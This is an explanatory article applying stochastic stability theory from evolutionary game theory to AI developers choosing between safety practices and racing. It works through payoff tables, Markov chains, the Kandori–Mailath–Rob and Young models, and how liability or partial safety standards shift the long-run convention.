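# Stochastic stability and the long-run choice between safety and racing among AI developers

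## Safety and racing as rival conventions

Stochastic stability is a concept from evolutionary game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how behaviour spreads among players who keep adjusting to one another. It applies when more than one pattern of behaviour can sustain itself. Ordinary game theory identifies such patterns but usually does not determine which one a group will settle into. Stochastic stability theory is used to find which pattern prevails over a very long run when players revise their choices and occasionally make mistakes. Economists worked out its main results in the early 1990s.

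Developers of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, may be in such a situation. Each developer, or lab, can keep to safety practices that slow it down, such as long testing before release, or drop them to move faster. A lab can take its time if it trusts its rivals to do the same, but may feel it has to hurry if it expects them to hurry. If so, either caution or racing can sustain itself once it is widespread.

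### A game with two equilibria

In this example, five labs each choose to be safe or to race. The table shows what a lab earns against one rival, and its overall payoff is the average across its four rivals. The numbers are illustrative and stand for everything a lab cares about, including revenue, reputation and its own exposure to disaster.

| | Rival is safe | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is safe | 10 | 0 |
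| Lab races | 8 | 4 |

A best reply is the option that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Here, the best reply is to play safe if rivals do (a payoff of 10 rather than 8) and to race if they race (4 rather than 0). A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player is giving a best reply, so nobody gains by changing their choice alone. It is strict if anyone who did so would lose. All-safe and all-racing are both strict equilibria. They are also conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that each player wants to follow as long as enough others do.

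How many is enough? Suppose a share p of a lab's rivals are safe. Being safe earns it 10p on average, and racing earns it 8p + 4(1 − p). The two are equal at the switching threshold, written p*:

p* = (4 − 0) / ((10 − 8) + (4 − 0)) = 2/3

The 4 in the numerator is what a lab loses by being safe while everyone else races, and the 2 in the denominator is what it loses by racing while everyone else is safe. Because a lab loses twice as much by wrongly trusting its rivals as by wrongly suspecting them, it needs to be fairly confident that they will be safe before it will be safe itself. With four rivals, safety has the higher payoff if three of them are safe (7.5 against 7), but racing does if only two are (6 against 5).

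John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced two ways to rank the equilibria of such a game. All-safe is payoff-dominant because it gives every lab a payoff of 10, compared with 4 under all-racing. All-racing is risk-dominant because racing is the best reply for a lab that thinks each rival is equally likely to race or play safe. In a symmetric game with two options, racing is risk-dominant whenever p* is above one half.

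Liability could cut the lone racer's payoff from 8 to 4, for instance if courts made a lab pay whenever its practices fell short of the rest of the industry's. The threshold would then be (4 − 0) / ((10 − 4) + (4 − 0)) = 0.4, making safe risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. Safety would be a lab's best reply if at least two of its four rivals were safe. All-safe would still yield 10 and all-racing 4, and both would still be strict equilibria. The change affects only what a lab earns by racing while the others are safe, which no lab does in either equilibrium.

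### Dilemma or coordination game

This analysis assumes that a lab's best reply is to match its rivals. If the lone racer's payoff rises to 12, racing yields more than safety against both a safe rival (12 to 10) and a racing one (4 to 0), which makes it a dominant strategy. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player follows its own interest and all end up with 4 when they could have had 10. The formula for p* gives 2, which is impossible for a share of rivals. Mistakes may lead a lab to stop racing for a while, but the group has no second convention to settle into, so there is no selection between conventions for the theory to explain.

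Many commentators think the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Ninguém freia sozinho* ("Nobody brakes alone", 2026), a column in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, defends this reading for AI companies. It argues that a company that brakes while a competitor accelerates loses market share, talent, capital and leadership, perhaps for good, whereas if all accelerate, none falls behind. Braking alone is a losing move in both games (the 0 in the table). The dispute is over whether a lab also gains by racing when its rivals hold back. The column claims that anyone who departs from prudent conduct gains an immediate advantage. Its reason is that the risk from a badly calibrated model falls on third parties, so a lab that would not bear the losses from a disaster has little to weigh against the market it could win.

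*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, presents the opposite case. Each of two sides either builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or pauses. If neither builds, both get zero. A lone builder wins W if it keeps control of its system and suffers a catastrophe D if it loses control, which happens with probability q. Building alone therefore beats a mutual pause only if (1 − q) × W exceeds q times the size of D. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the two options are equal at q = 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, they are equal at q = 1%. Above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt, the usual name for a coordination game like the one in the table.

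*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, whom it quotes as holding that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By the essay's arithmetic, 50% is the right threshold only if doom is no worse than winning is good. One reader answered that this might not be so far-fetched, since a decision-maker who sees rapid superintelligence as an escape from ageing and death could value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold again. Katja Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even for the selfish interests of whoever does it.

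Formal models mostly find that the race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries. The first to reach artificial general intelligence receives A, the other receives B, and both suffer a loss c from disaster if either has accelerated. A cautious country has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating alone thus raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c and a coordination game if it is less than c. If the rival accelerates, a country suffers the loss whatever it does, so accelerating remains its best reply however large c is.

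That last feature affects which equilibrium is selected. With these payoffs, the formula for p* gives a threshold equal to the racer's gain divided by c. When c is only slightly larger than the gain, all-safe is an equilibrium, but a country will choose safety only if it is nearly certain that its rival will too. Racing stops being risk-dominant only when c is more than twice the gain. The LessWrong essay's payoffs behave in much the same way, and so do those of a laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where a company that always chooses the unsafe option risks losing everything it has earned. The right-hand column below comes from applying the formula for p* to each set of payoffs.

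| Model | All-safe becomes an equilibrium | Safe becomes risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | when the shared cost exceeds the racer's gain | when it exceeds twice the gain |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, with doom nine times as bad as winning is good | at a 10% chance of doom | at about 18% |
| *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, with each company always safe or always unsafe | at a risk of about 0.515 | at about 0.66 |

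Showing that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma therefore does less for safety than it may seem to. In the range between the two columns, mutual restraint is stable, but racing is still the better bet for a lab that is unsure what its rivals will do. The running game, where p* is 2/3, falls in that range. The essay is right that the fear of losing to a rival never turns its stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear raises p* because it makes pausing while a rival builds worse for the lab.

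*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to modelling actual labs. Two profit-maximising firms choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds that knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting restraint from a level start is not. At intermediate risk, racing and "pacing" (the firms advance in step with safety knowledge) are both equilibria. At high risk, only the pacing equilibrium remains. In one intermediate-risk example, a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, against 0.3448 if it had raced at once. This loss of about 1.5% makes slowing down alone a mistake, even though two level firms that both paced would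 earn 0.4 each on the same parameters.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about two states, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also find that the race can be either a coordination game or a dilemma. A smaller advantage for the winner widens the range in which a mutual pause is stable. But near-parity favours the race, they find, because rivals are most tempted to sprint when they are almost level. This counts against the coordination reading if the leading labs are close together. The evolutionary model of the AI race in *To regulate or not* (2019) likewise yields a dilemma only under specific conditions.

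Some of the disagreement may be about time horizons. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same kind of race as the laboratory game above. In each round, an unsafe choice moves a company forward by 1.5 units and a safe one by 1.0, and unsafe yields more whatever the rival does. The harm comes only later, through accumulated risk. Unsafe development therefore looks like a dominant strategy over a single product release, even though the race as a whole may have two equilibria. Nobody has measured the payoffs of real labs, and the models cannot supply them. The models do indicate that the coordination reading requires a lab to expect to bear much of the harm from a disaster itself and to look beyond its next release.

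### Why the equilibria leave the question open

If the coordination reading is correct, equilibrium analysis gives two answers and no way to choose between them. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is stable, but neither friend can use the theory to predict where the other will go.

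One might hope that labs would talk to each other and agree on the outcome they all prefer. In the running game, though, a lab that fully intends to race earns 8 if its rival is safe and only 4 if the rival races as well. It too would like its rival to be safe, so it has every reason to promise safety, and the promise by itself proves little. (In the liability variant a racing lab earns 4 either way and has nothing to gain from the deception.)

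The alternative is to follow the labs over time with a Markov chain, a process that moves at random among a set of states, where the chances of the next move depend only on the present state. Here the state is the number of the five labs that are currently safe, from zero to five. At each step, a randomly chosen lab looks at the other four and adopts its best reply.

If all five labs are safe, none switches. If four are safe, the lone racer sees four safe rivals and returns to safety at its next revision, while the others see three safe rivals and stay safe. If two or fewer are safe, the safe labs switch to racing as they revise, until all five are racing. If exactly three are safe, every lab wants to switch, because each safe lab sees only two safe rivals and each racing lab sees three. The outcome then depends on which lab revises first. Since three of the five are safe, the group ends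 up racing with probability 3/5 and returns to safety with probability 2/5. Under the liability variant, this split occurs when two labs are safe, and the group then returns to safety with probability 3/5.

This shows where the labs go from a given start, but not which convention prevails in general, because the process never leaves zero or five once it gets there. A stationary distribution gives the share of time that a random process spends in each state over the very long run. Without mistakes, the five-lab chain has many stationary distributions. One puts all of the time at five, another puts all of it at zero, and any mixture of these two is also stationary, so the long-run outcome depends entirely on history.

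If any lab may occasionally pick the wrong option, however, the process can get from every state to every other. Because the number of states is finite, it then has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time spent in each state, wherever the process began. Suppose that each year a safety convention has a 2% chance of collapsing into a race, and a race has a 1% chance of giving way to safety. Over a long period the collapses and recoveries must balance, so the share of time spent safe, times 0.02, equals the share spent racing, times 0.01. Racing therefore takes up two thirds of the time. If both chances were ten times smaller, each convention would last ten times longer, but the shares would stay the same. The ratio of the two chances determines which convention prevails, and that ratio depends on how many mistakes it takes to tip the group in each direction.

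## How rare mistakes select one convention in the Kandori–Mailath–Rob model

In the Kandori–Mailath–Rob model, introduced in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), that count of mistakes determines which convention is selected. The players need very little foresight. They drift towards whichever option is currently doing better, but occasionally one of them does the opposite.

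### The model and its theorem

The population has N players, and the state is the number who currently choose safety. Each period has two steps. In the first, players revise their choices, and the option that currently earns more gains players from the other. The model specifies the direction of this movement but not its speed. *Learning*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Yildiz, uses the fastest case as an example, in which the whole population switches to the higher-earning option at once.

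In the second step, each player independently makes a mistake with a small probability ε and ends up with the other option. Kandori, Mailath and Rob call this a "mutation", a term borrowed from biology. The mathematics is the same whether the player slipped, tried something out or changed its management. In a large population, one player's mistake cannot unsettle either convention, because everyone else's best reply stays the same. But because mistakes never stop, enough of them will eventually happen at the same time to move the group across the threshold.

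The last step is to let ε shrink towards zero and see where the stationary distribution ends up. A state is stochastically stable if it keeps a positive share of the time in this limit. (Mailath and colleagues call such states "long-run equilibria".)

The Kandori–Mailath–Rob theorem covers symmetric games with two players and two options, where "everyone picks A" and "everyone picks B" are both strict equilibria. If the population is large, the long-run equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, which is all-racing in the running game and all-safe in the liability variant.

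The proof counts the mistakes needed to move from one convention to the other. Take 99 players with the payoffs from the running example, so that safe is the best reply once about two thirds of the others are safe. If everyone races, about 66 players have to choose safety by mistake before the rest will follow. If everyone is safe, about 33 players racing by mistake are enough to start a race. Mistakes are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and the chance of a recovery is of order ε^66, while the chance of a collapse is of order ε^33. Both chances are tiny, but the shares of time depend only on their ratio, as in the example with the 2% and 1% chances. The ratio of time spent safe to time spent racing is therefore of order ε^33, which goes to zero as ε does.

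For a general threshold p*, the exponent in that ratio is (2p* − 1) × N. When p* is above one half, the exponent is positive, and the share of time spent racing approaches one as ε approaches zero. When p* is below one half, the exponent is negative, and the share of time spent on safety approaches one instead. Many different groups of 66 players could make the mistakes, but the number of such groups does not grow as ε shrinks, so it cannot offset the extra powers of ε.

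Sandholm (2006), in *Simple Formulas for Stationary Distributions and Stochastically Stable States*, describes a way to do the same count by drawing a line. The line runs from the left, where nobody plays safe, to the right, where everybody does. It falls at a steady rate wherever racing is the best reply and rises at the same rate wherever safe is. If it ends below its starting height, racing prevails. With a threshold of 2/3, the line falls for two thirds of the way and rises for one third, so it ends well below where it started.

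Mailath and colleagues single out one case in which the long-run equilibrium is sure to be the better, payoff-dominant one. This happens when both options have the same security level, which is the least an option can pay. Safe is risk-dominant if its two payoffs add up to more than racing's two. If the worst payoffs are equal, they cancel from this comparison, leaving only the payoffs players get when everyone does the same.

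In the running game, by contrast, the worst payoff, or security level, is 0 for a safe lab and 4 for a racing lab. To make the two equal, a penalty would have to cut the lone racer's payoff to 0. But safe can be risk-dominant without equal security levels. In the liability variant they are still 0 and 4, and safe is risk-dominant because 10 + 0 is greater than 4 + 4.

### Five labs, one revision at a time

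With five labs, we can work out the whole distribution by hand if only one lab revises at a time, as in the version Sandholm analyses. In each period, one randomly chosen lab revises. With probability 1 − ε it adopts its best reply to the other four, and with probability ε it adopts the other option. In the running game, safe is the best reply only if at least three of the four rivals are safe.

As in the mistake-free chain, the group can move toward either all-safe or all-racing only when exactly three labs are safe. It therefore takes two mistakes to leave all-safe, with the second made before the first lab corrects its own, and three to leave all-racing.

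From all-safe, the first mistake occurs with probability ε in any period. The lone racer is the next to revise with probability 1/5, and it then almost certainly returns to safety. One of the four safe labs revises next with probability 4/5 and errs with probability ε, so the second mistake comes before the correction with probability about 4ε. With three labs still safe, the group goes on to all-racing with probability 3/5. The probability that a collapse begins in any period is the product of these, about 2.4ε². The same reasoning for the way out of all-racing gives ε × 4ε × 1.5ε × 2/5, or about 2.4ε³, so a recovery is about ε times as likely as a collapse.

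These are approximations for small ε, but the exact answer can also be calculated. The number of safe labs can change by only one per period, so moves from two safe labs to three must alternate with moves from three to two. In the long run, the two moves are therefore equally frequent. Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, calls the equations that express this equality the detailed balance conditions.

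When two of the five labs are safe, the number rises to three if a random draw selects one of the three racing labs and that lab errs, which has probability (3/5) × ε. When three are safe, the number falls to two if the draw selects one of the safe labs and that lab follows its best reply, which is to race. This has probability (3/5) × (1 − ε). If moves in the two directions are equally frequent, the time spent with three labs safe divided by the time spent with two safe is ε/(1 − ε). This ratio, r, is the odds of a mistake, and it equals 1/19 when ε = 0.05.

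The other boundaries work the same way. The ratios between neighbouring states, going up from all-racing, are:

- one safe lab to none: 5r
- two to one: 2r
- three to two: r
- four to three: 1/(2r)
- five to four: 1/(5r)

Multiplying all five gives r, so all-safe is r times as likely as all-racing. The steps toward all-safe that need mistakes contribute three factors of r, and the steps where safe is the best reply cancel two of them. These match the three mistakes needed to leave all-racing and the two needed to leave all-safe.

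The table shows the full result, with the weight of all-racing set to 1 in the running game and the weight of all-safe set to 1 in the liability variant. The shares are for a mistake probability of 5%.

| Labs that are safe | Running game: weight | Share of time | Liability variant: weight | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73.6% | r | 3.9% |
| 1 | 5r | 19.4% | 5r² | 1.0% |
| 2 | 10r² | 2.0% | 10r³ | 0.1% |
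| 3 | 10r³ | 0.1% | 10r² | 2.0% |
| 4 | 5r² | 1.0% | 5r | 19.4% |
| 5 | r | 3.9% | 1 | 73.6% |

In the running game, the three states with a racing majority have a combined weight of 1 + 5r + 10r². The three with a safe majority have a combined weight of r + 5r² + 10r³, which is the same sum multiplied by r. The share of time with a safe majority is therefore r/(1 + r), which equals ε, so if labs err 5% of the time, there is a safe majority 5% of the time.

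In the liability variant, a lab's best reply is safe if at least two of its rivals are safe. It takes two mistakes to leave all-racing and three to leave all-safe, so the distribution is the mirror image of the earlier one. A majority of the labs is safe 95% of the time.

This simple result depends on the two counts differing by one. If a lone racer earned 9 instead, all-safe would still be a strict equilibrium, since 9 is less than 10, but a lab would prefer safety only if all four rivals were safe (with three safe rivals, it would earn 7.5 by being safe and 7.75 by racing). One mistake could then start a race, but ending one would take four. All-safe would be r³ times as likely as all-racing, or about 1/6,900 as likely at a 5% mistake rate.

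Payoff changes that do not alter the counts have no effect. Liability that cut the lone racer's payoff from 8 to 6.5 would leave the safe share at 5%, and a further cut to 5.5 would lift it to 95%. The switch comes at 6, where p* is one half. If real labs behaved like this, a regulator could raise penalties for some time without seeing any result and wrongly conclude that penalties did not work.

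### How far the result depends on very rare mistakes

The model assumes a mistake rate near zero for mathematical convenience, which Sandholm considers unrealistic because economic agents err too often. The result here depends little on this assumption. All-racing is more likely than all-safe whenever r is below 1, meaning that labs choose the best response more than half of the time. Sandholm proves a version of this for large populations. If only the two states where everyone acts alike can be selected, changing the noise level cannot reverse which one is selected.

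A higher mistake rate weakens the convention. At ε = 1%, all five labs are racing 94% of the time. At 20%, a majority is still racing 80% of the time, but all five are racing only 28% of the time, and an observer might see a mixed industry with no convention. Part of the reason is that there is only one way for all five labs to race, but five ways for exactly one to be safe and ten ways for exactly two to be, so random departures push the group towards a mix.

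Larger groups behave in much the same way. One of Sandholm's examples is a stag hunt in which a player who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the partner does, and one who hunts stag gets 3 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. The threshold is 2/3, as in the running game. With 100 players who each err 5% of the time, between 88 and 100 of them hunt hare nearly all of the time.

This selection result depends on mistakes being equally likely in both directions and in every state. If labs slipped into racing less often than they slipped out of it, we would have to weight mistakes by how rare they are, not just count them.

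### Where the five-lab version departs from the original

The five-lab chain differs from the 1993 model in two ways, one of which is timing. In the fastest version of the 1993 model, everyone revises in every period, so the mistakes that overturn a convention have to happen in the same period. When only one revises at a time, the mistakes can be spread over several periods, as long as they happen faster than they are corrected. Timing affects how long a group waits for a convention to change, but not how many mistakes the change requires.

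The other difference is that each of the five labs compares what it would earn from either option, while in the original model an option grows if its current users earn more than the other option's users. The two comparisons agree in a large population but can differ among five labs, because a lab is not its own rival. When four labs are safe and one races, the racer has four safe rivals and earns 8, while each safe lab has only three and earns 7.5. Racing would therefore grow under the original rule, even though the racer would earn 10 by going back to safety.

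Under the original rule, one mistake would therefore be enough to end the all-safe convention in the running game, and racing would prevail even more strongly. The original rule also changes the result in the liability variant, where a racing lab always earns 4, and safe labs earn 5 each if there are three of them but only 2.5 each if there are two. Leaving either convention takes three mistakes, and with every lab revising at once, the group would spend half its time in each, even though safe is risk-dominant.

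This is why the theorem is about large populations. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen give a condition for finite ones that holds for a wide class of processes moving one step at a time, whatever the mutation rate. Write a and b for what option A earns against A and against B, and c and d for what B earns against A and against B. Then A is the more common option if

a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2)

For very large N, this reduces to a + b > c + d, which is risk dominance. Under the liability payoffs, the condition favours safety only if there are more than six labs, and under the running payoffs it fails for any number of labs. The 95% figure for five labs therefore depends on labs reasoning about their own prospects. Labs that simply copied whichever lab was doing best would not reach it.

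### Why the better convention can lose

The number of mistakes needed to move the labs from one convention to the other depends only on the point at which a lab would switch, not on how well off the labs are under either convention. Suppose we add 90 to whatever a lab earns against a safe rival, so that a safe lab gets 100 and a racing lab 98. Labs now get 100 each when all are safe and still get 4 when all race. But a lab still loses 2 by racing among safe rivals and 4 by being safe among racing ones, so the threshold stays at 2/3 and the labs are still mostly safe only 5% of the time.

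The added 90 stands for any benefit that a lab gets from its rivals' caution whether or not it is cautious itself. A lower chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone is partly such a benefit. It makes the race more regrettable but no less likely. Only the part of the benefit that a lab would lose by racing affects how likely the race is.

The liability variant changes that part. At a 5% mistake rate, it raises a lab's average long-run payoff from about 4.3 to about 9.0 by changing how much time the labs spend in each convention. Liability would look like a pure cost to a lab racing alone, but over a long enough period that lab would be better off with it.

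### Why the starting point ceases to matter

It may seem odd that a small chance of error should wipe out the hold that history has on labs that never make mistakes.

Two groups of five labs could have the same payoffs and mistake rate but start differently, one all-safe and the other all-racing. Mistakes allow each group to reach every state, so the two will eventually have the same number of safe labs at the same time. From then on, the same forecast applies to both, because the chances of the next move depend only on the present state. The different starts can affect only the period before that moment, which is a negligible part of a long enough record.

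The stationary distribution gives the long-run share of time the group spends in each state, and it can also give the probability of finding the group in each state at a single, very distant date. *Analysis of these models*, a chapter of the textbook Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics, says that the second interpretation holds if the process can also stay in at least one state from one period to the next.

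The theory must first let time run to infinity at a fixed mistake rate ε and only then let ε shrink toward zero, because if ε were zero from the outset, the two imaginary groups would never meet. As ε shrinks, the single stationary distribution approaches one of the many that the mistake-free chain has. In the running game, this limit puts all its weight on the state with zero safe labs.

An actual group's starting point matters until enough mistakes accumulate, which can take a very long time. In the textbook's example, with 30 players and a mistake rate of about one in ten billion, the long-run distribution describes the group's behavior well only after about ten billion revisions.

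## Young's adaptive play and games with more than two options

In the Kandori–Mailath–Rob model, every lab responds to what all the others are currently doing. In H. Peyton Young's model, published the same year in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), each player knows only a few past plays, and different players may know different ones. Young also gave a way to count mistakes that works for any finite number of conventions. With three conventions, the result can differ from what one would expect from comparing them in pairs.

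### Replying to a sample of the past

Young calls the process adaptive play. The population consists of one class of players for each role in the game, such as buyers and sellers. Each round has four steps:

1. Chance picks one player from each class.
2. Each of them looks at k rounds, drawn at random from the last m.
3. Each works out the best reply to what the other roles did in those k rounds.
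4. Each plays that reply, except that with a small probability ε it makes a mistake and picks some other option.

The state of the process is the record of the last m rounds. A convention is a record in which the players played the same strict equilibrium m times in a row. Every sample from such a record shows the same equilibrium, so without mistakes nobody has a reason to change.

In the running game, suppose each round matches an established lab with a newcomer, and each sees 10 of the last 30 rounds. Safe is the best reply if at least seven of the ten sampled rivals were safe. Starting from all-safe, suppose four established labs race by mistake within 30 rounds. A newcomer whose sample includes all four sees only six safe plays, so it races. Later newcomers may draw the same rounds. If enough of them do, established labs will begin to see samples full of racing newcomers and will race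 too. Such a run of draws is unlikely, but its probability does not vanish as mistakes become rarer, so the collapse requires only four mistakes.

Leaving all-racing takes seven mistakes, so racing prevails in the long run. Under the liability variant, leaving all-safe takes six mistakes and leaving all-racing takes four. Four are enough because a lab that sees exactly four safe plays is indifferent and may choose either option. Safety then prevails, which matches the two-option theorem's result for a large population.

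Play is sure to settle down only if sampling is incomplete. Suppose that labs remember one round and always see it. If the established lab was safe and the newcomer raced, each replies to the other's last move, so the established lab now races and the newcomer is safe. They then keep swapping forever. If they remembered two rounds but sampled only one, both might see a rival that raced. They would then both race, and after another such draw the record would contain only racing. *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010) describes the same problem with a longer memory. Two players each want exactly one of them to yield, but both draw the same conclusion from the same full record, so they can fail to coordinate in every round.

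Young's convergence theorem covers weakly acyclic games, in which from every starting point some sequence of best replies leads to a strict equilibrium. If players sample a small enough share of the record of past play, there are a number of rounds M and a probability p > 0 such that, whatever the record, play reaches a convention within M rounds with probability at least p. The probability that play has not reached a convention after rM rounds is therefore at most (1 − p)^r, which goes to zero as r grows.

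A small change to the sampling can undo the selection result. In a variant by Hurkens that Bokrantz discusses, players sample with replacement, so the same past play can appear several times in one sample. A newcomer might then draw a single mistaken play ten times and conclude that every established lab is racing. One mistake is enough to overturn either convention, and both are played for a positive share of the time in the long run. The prediction in favour of the risk-dominant convention therefore holds only if players can tell repeated reports of one incident from reports of separate incidents.

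### Counting mistakes with trees

With two conventions, it is enough to compare the number of mistakes needed to go each way. With three or more, the cheapest route between two of them may pass through another, and Young's tree method takes this into account:

1. List the conventions.
2. For each ordered pair, find the resistance, which is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the group from the first convention to the second.
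3. Choose one convention as the root. Draw one arrow out of each of the others, so that following the arrows always leads to the root. The result is a tree, and its cost is the sum of the resistances along its arrows.
4. Find the cheapest tree for that root. Its cost is the root's stochastic potential.
5. Repeat for every root. The conventions with the lowest stochastic potential are the stochastically stable ones.

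A convention's tree has a low total if the group can reach that convention from all the others with few mistakes. The tree leaves out the arrow out of that convention, but every other convention's tree includes one, so a convention that is hard to leave raises the other trees' totals. In the running game, each tree is a single arrow. The arrow into all-racing takes four mistakes, and the arrow into all-safe takes seven.

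Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, considers three possible conventions for who controls property in a marriage. The man may own everything, the woman may own everything, or they may own it jointly. If the partners propose different arrangements, both get nothing. Joint ownership gives each of them 3, while sole ownership gives the owner 5 and the other partner 1. Players in this version respond to all of the previous round's play, though some repeat their last choice.

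When men own everything, women have the most to gain from change. A woman who proposes male ownership gets 1 if the man agrees, and one who proposes female ownership gets 5 if he agrees to that. The two proposals have equal expected payoffs once one man in six is ready to accept female ownership. Switching directly from one form of sole ownership to the other therefore has a resistance of 1/6, measured as a share of the class that makes the mistakes. By the same reasoning, the resistance is 1/4 for moving from sole to joint ownership and 3/8 for moving back.

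Three conventions give nine trees, three for each root. The lowest-resistance tree for joint ownership runs from one form of sole ownership to the other and then to joint ownership, with a total resistance of 1/6 + 1/4, or 10/24. The lowest-resistance tree for either form of sole ownership has a total of 3/8 + 1/6, or 13/24. Joint ownership is therefore stochastically stable. Young explains that very unequal norms are easy to dislodge because a few deviations are enough to make the dissatisfied side try something else.

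Pairwise comparisons would have given the same answer here, because joint ownership is harder to leave than to enter when compared with each form of sole ownership. The two methods may not agree in other games, since, as Bokrantz notes, the link between risk dominance and stochastic stability does not extend from two-by-two games to more general ones.

### A partial safety standard as a stepping stone

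Suppose labs in the game used as the running example get a third option, a partial safety standard that requires some testing but much less than full safety. The payoffs for safe and racing labs against each other stay the same, and the new payoffs are again illustrative.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is partial | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab is safe | 10 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Lab is partial | 8 | 7 | 3.5 |
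| Lab races | 8 | 5.5 | 4 |

All three options are now conventions. A partial lab earns 0.5 less than a racer would against a racing rival, but 1.5 more against a partial one. If a quarter of the labs adopt the partial standard by mistake, that is therefore enough to end a race. Once every lab is partial, a lab that switches to full safety earns 0.5 less than it would by staying partial against a partial rival, but 2 more against a safe one, so a fifth of the labs switching can lead the rest to do the same.

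Without the partial standard, two thirds of the labs have to become safe by mistake before the others will follow. With it, mistakes by a quarter of the labs, and then by a fifth, are enough. Full safety still collapses only if a third of the labs race by mistake.

The cheapest exits form a loop, from safe to racing, from racing to partial and from partial back to safe. Each convention's cheapest tree uses the exits of the other two:

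| Root | Arrows in the cheapest tree | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All-safe | racing to partial (1/4), partial to safe (1/5) | 0.45 |
| All-racing | partial to safe (1/5), safe to racing (1/3) | 0.53 |
| All-partial | safe to racing (1/3), racing to partial (1/4) | 0.58 |

All-safe has the lowest total, so it is stochastically stable, although racing still beats it in a direct comparison. Adding the partial standard reverses the long-run prediction, even though labs follow that standard almost none of the time.

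The result depends on how much less a lab earns from the partial standard than from full safety when its rivals are fully safe. If the partial standard earned 9 rather than 8 against fully safe rivals, labs would move from full safety to the partial standard more easily than they would move back, and the industry would spend nearly all its time at the partial standard. With the other payoffs unchanged, the long-run outcome switches from full safety to the partial standard when this payoff reaches about 8.7.

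With a laxer standard, the stochastically stable convention can also differ from the risk-dominant one. Suppose a partial lab earns 9.5 against a safe rival, and a racer earns 6.75 against a partial one because the standard now does little to hold racers back. Racing then risk-dominates each of the other two options in pairwise comparisons. For example, if half of a lab's rivals race and half are partial, racing earns 5.375 and the partial standard earns 5.25. But the partial standard is still the stochastically stable convention.

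The explanation is that a pairwise comparison leaves out mistakes towards the third option. Two thirds of the labs would have to adopt the partial standard by mistake to end a race directly. But if a quarter went fully safe by mistake, the partial standard would become the best reply for the rest, so the race could end without the others adopting full safety. Against a safe rival, a partial lab earns 1.5 more than a racer, and against a racing rival it earns 0.5 less, so one safe rival makes up for three racing ones. Moving from the partial standard back to racing takes mistakes by a third of the labs. Moving from full safety to the partial standard takes an eighth, and this step appears in both trees. The shares therefore add up to 1/8 + 1/4, or 9/24, in the tree for the partial standard and 1/8 + 1/3, or 11/24, in the tree for racing.

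### Radius and coradius

The number of trees grows quickly as options are added. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) gives a shortcut that often makes drawing them unnecessary. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of states from which play is certain to return to the convention if nobody makes further mistakes. Its radius is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the group out of this basin. Its coradius is the smallest number that is enough to bring the group into the basin from every other state. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the convention is the only stochastically stable one.

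In the game with the first partial standard, the radius of all-safe is 1/3 of the labs. All-safe is hardest to reach from all-racing, and the route through the partial standard requires mistakes by 1/4 and then 1/5 of the labs, or 9/20 in total (slightly less if some early mistakes still count when the second step begins). Since this is more than 1/3, the simple test is inconclusive.

The modified coradius subtracts from the resistance of a route the radius of each intermediate convention along the way. The radius of the partial standard is 1/5, so the modified resistance of the route through it is 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/5, or 1/4. From all-partial, the resistance is 1/5. The modified coradius is the larger of these two values, 1/4. This is below the radius of all-safe, 1/3, so the test correctly selects all-safe.

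The subtraction works because the two sets of mistakes do not have to happen together. Take 100 labs. Without the partial standard, a recovery takes about 67 mistakes, and the expected wait is of order 1/ε^67. With it, about 25 labs first have to adopt the partial standard at around the same time. The industry can then stay there until about 20 labs go fully safe, however long that takes. Falling back into a race would require about 75 mistakes, so the industry almost always moves on to full safety instead. The first step takes much longer than the second, so the whole wait is of order 1/ε^25. Ellison writes that evolution is "more rapid (and hence more powerful)" when it can proceed by small steps between intermediate steady states.

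The same approach extends the two-option theorem to games with any number of options. An option is ½-dominant if it is the best reply whenever at least half of a player's rivals choose it, whatever the others do. More than half of the players must leave the convention to overturn it, but at most half need to adopt it to establish it. Its radius is therefore larger than its coradius, at least in a large population, and Ellison shows that such a convention is always selected. With only two options, ½-dominance is the same as risk dominance.

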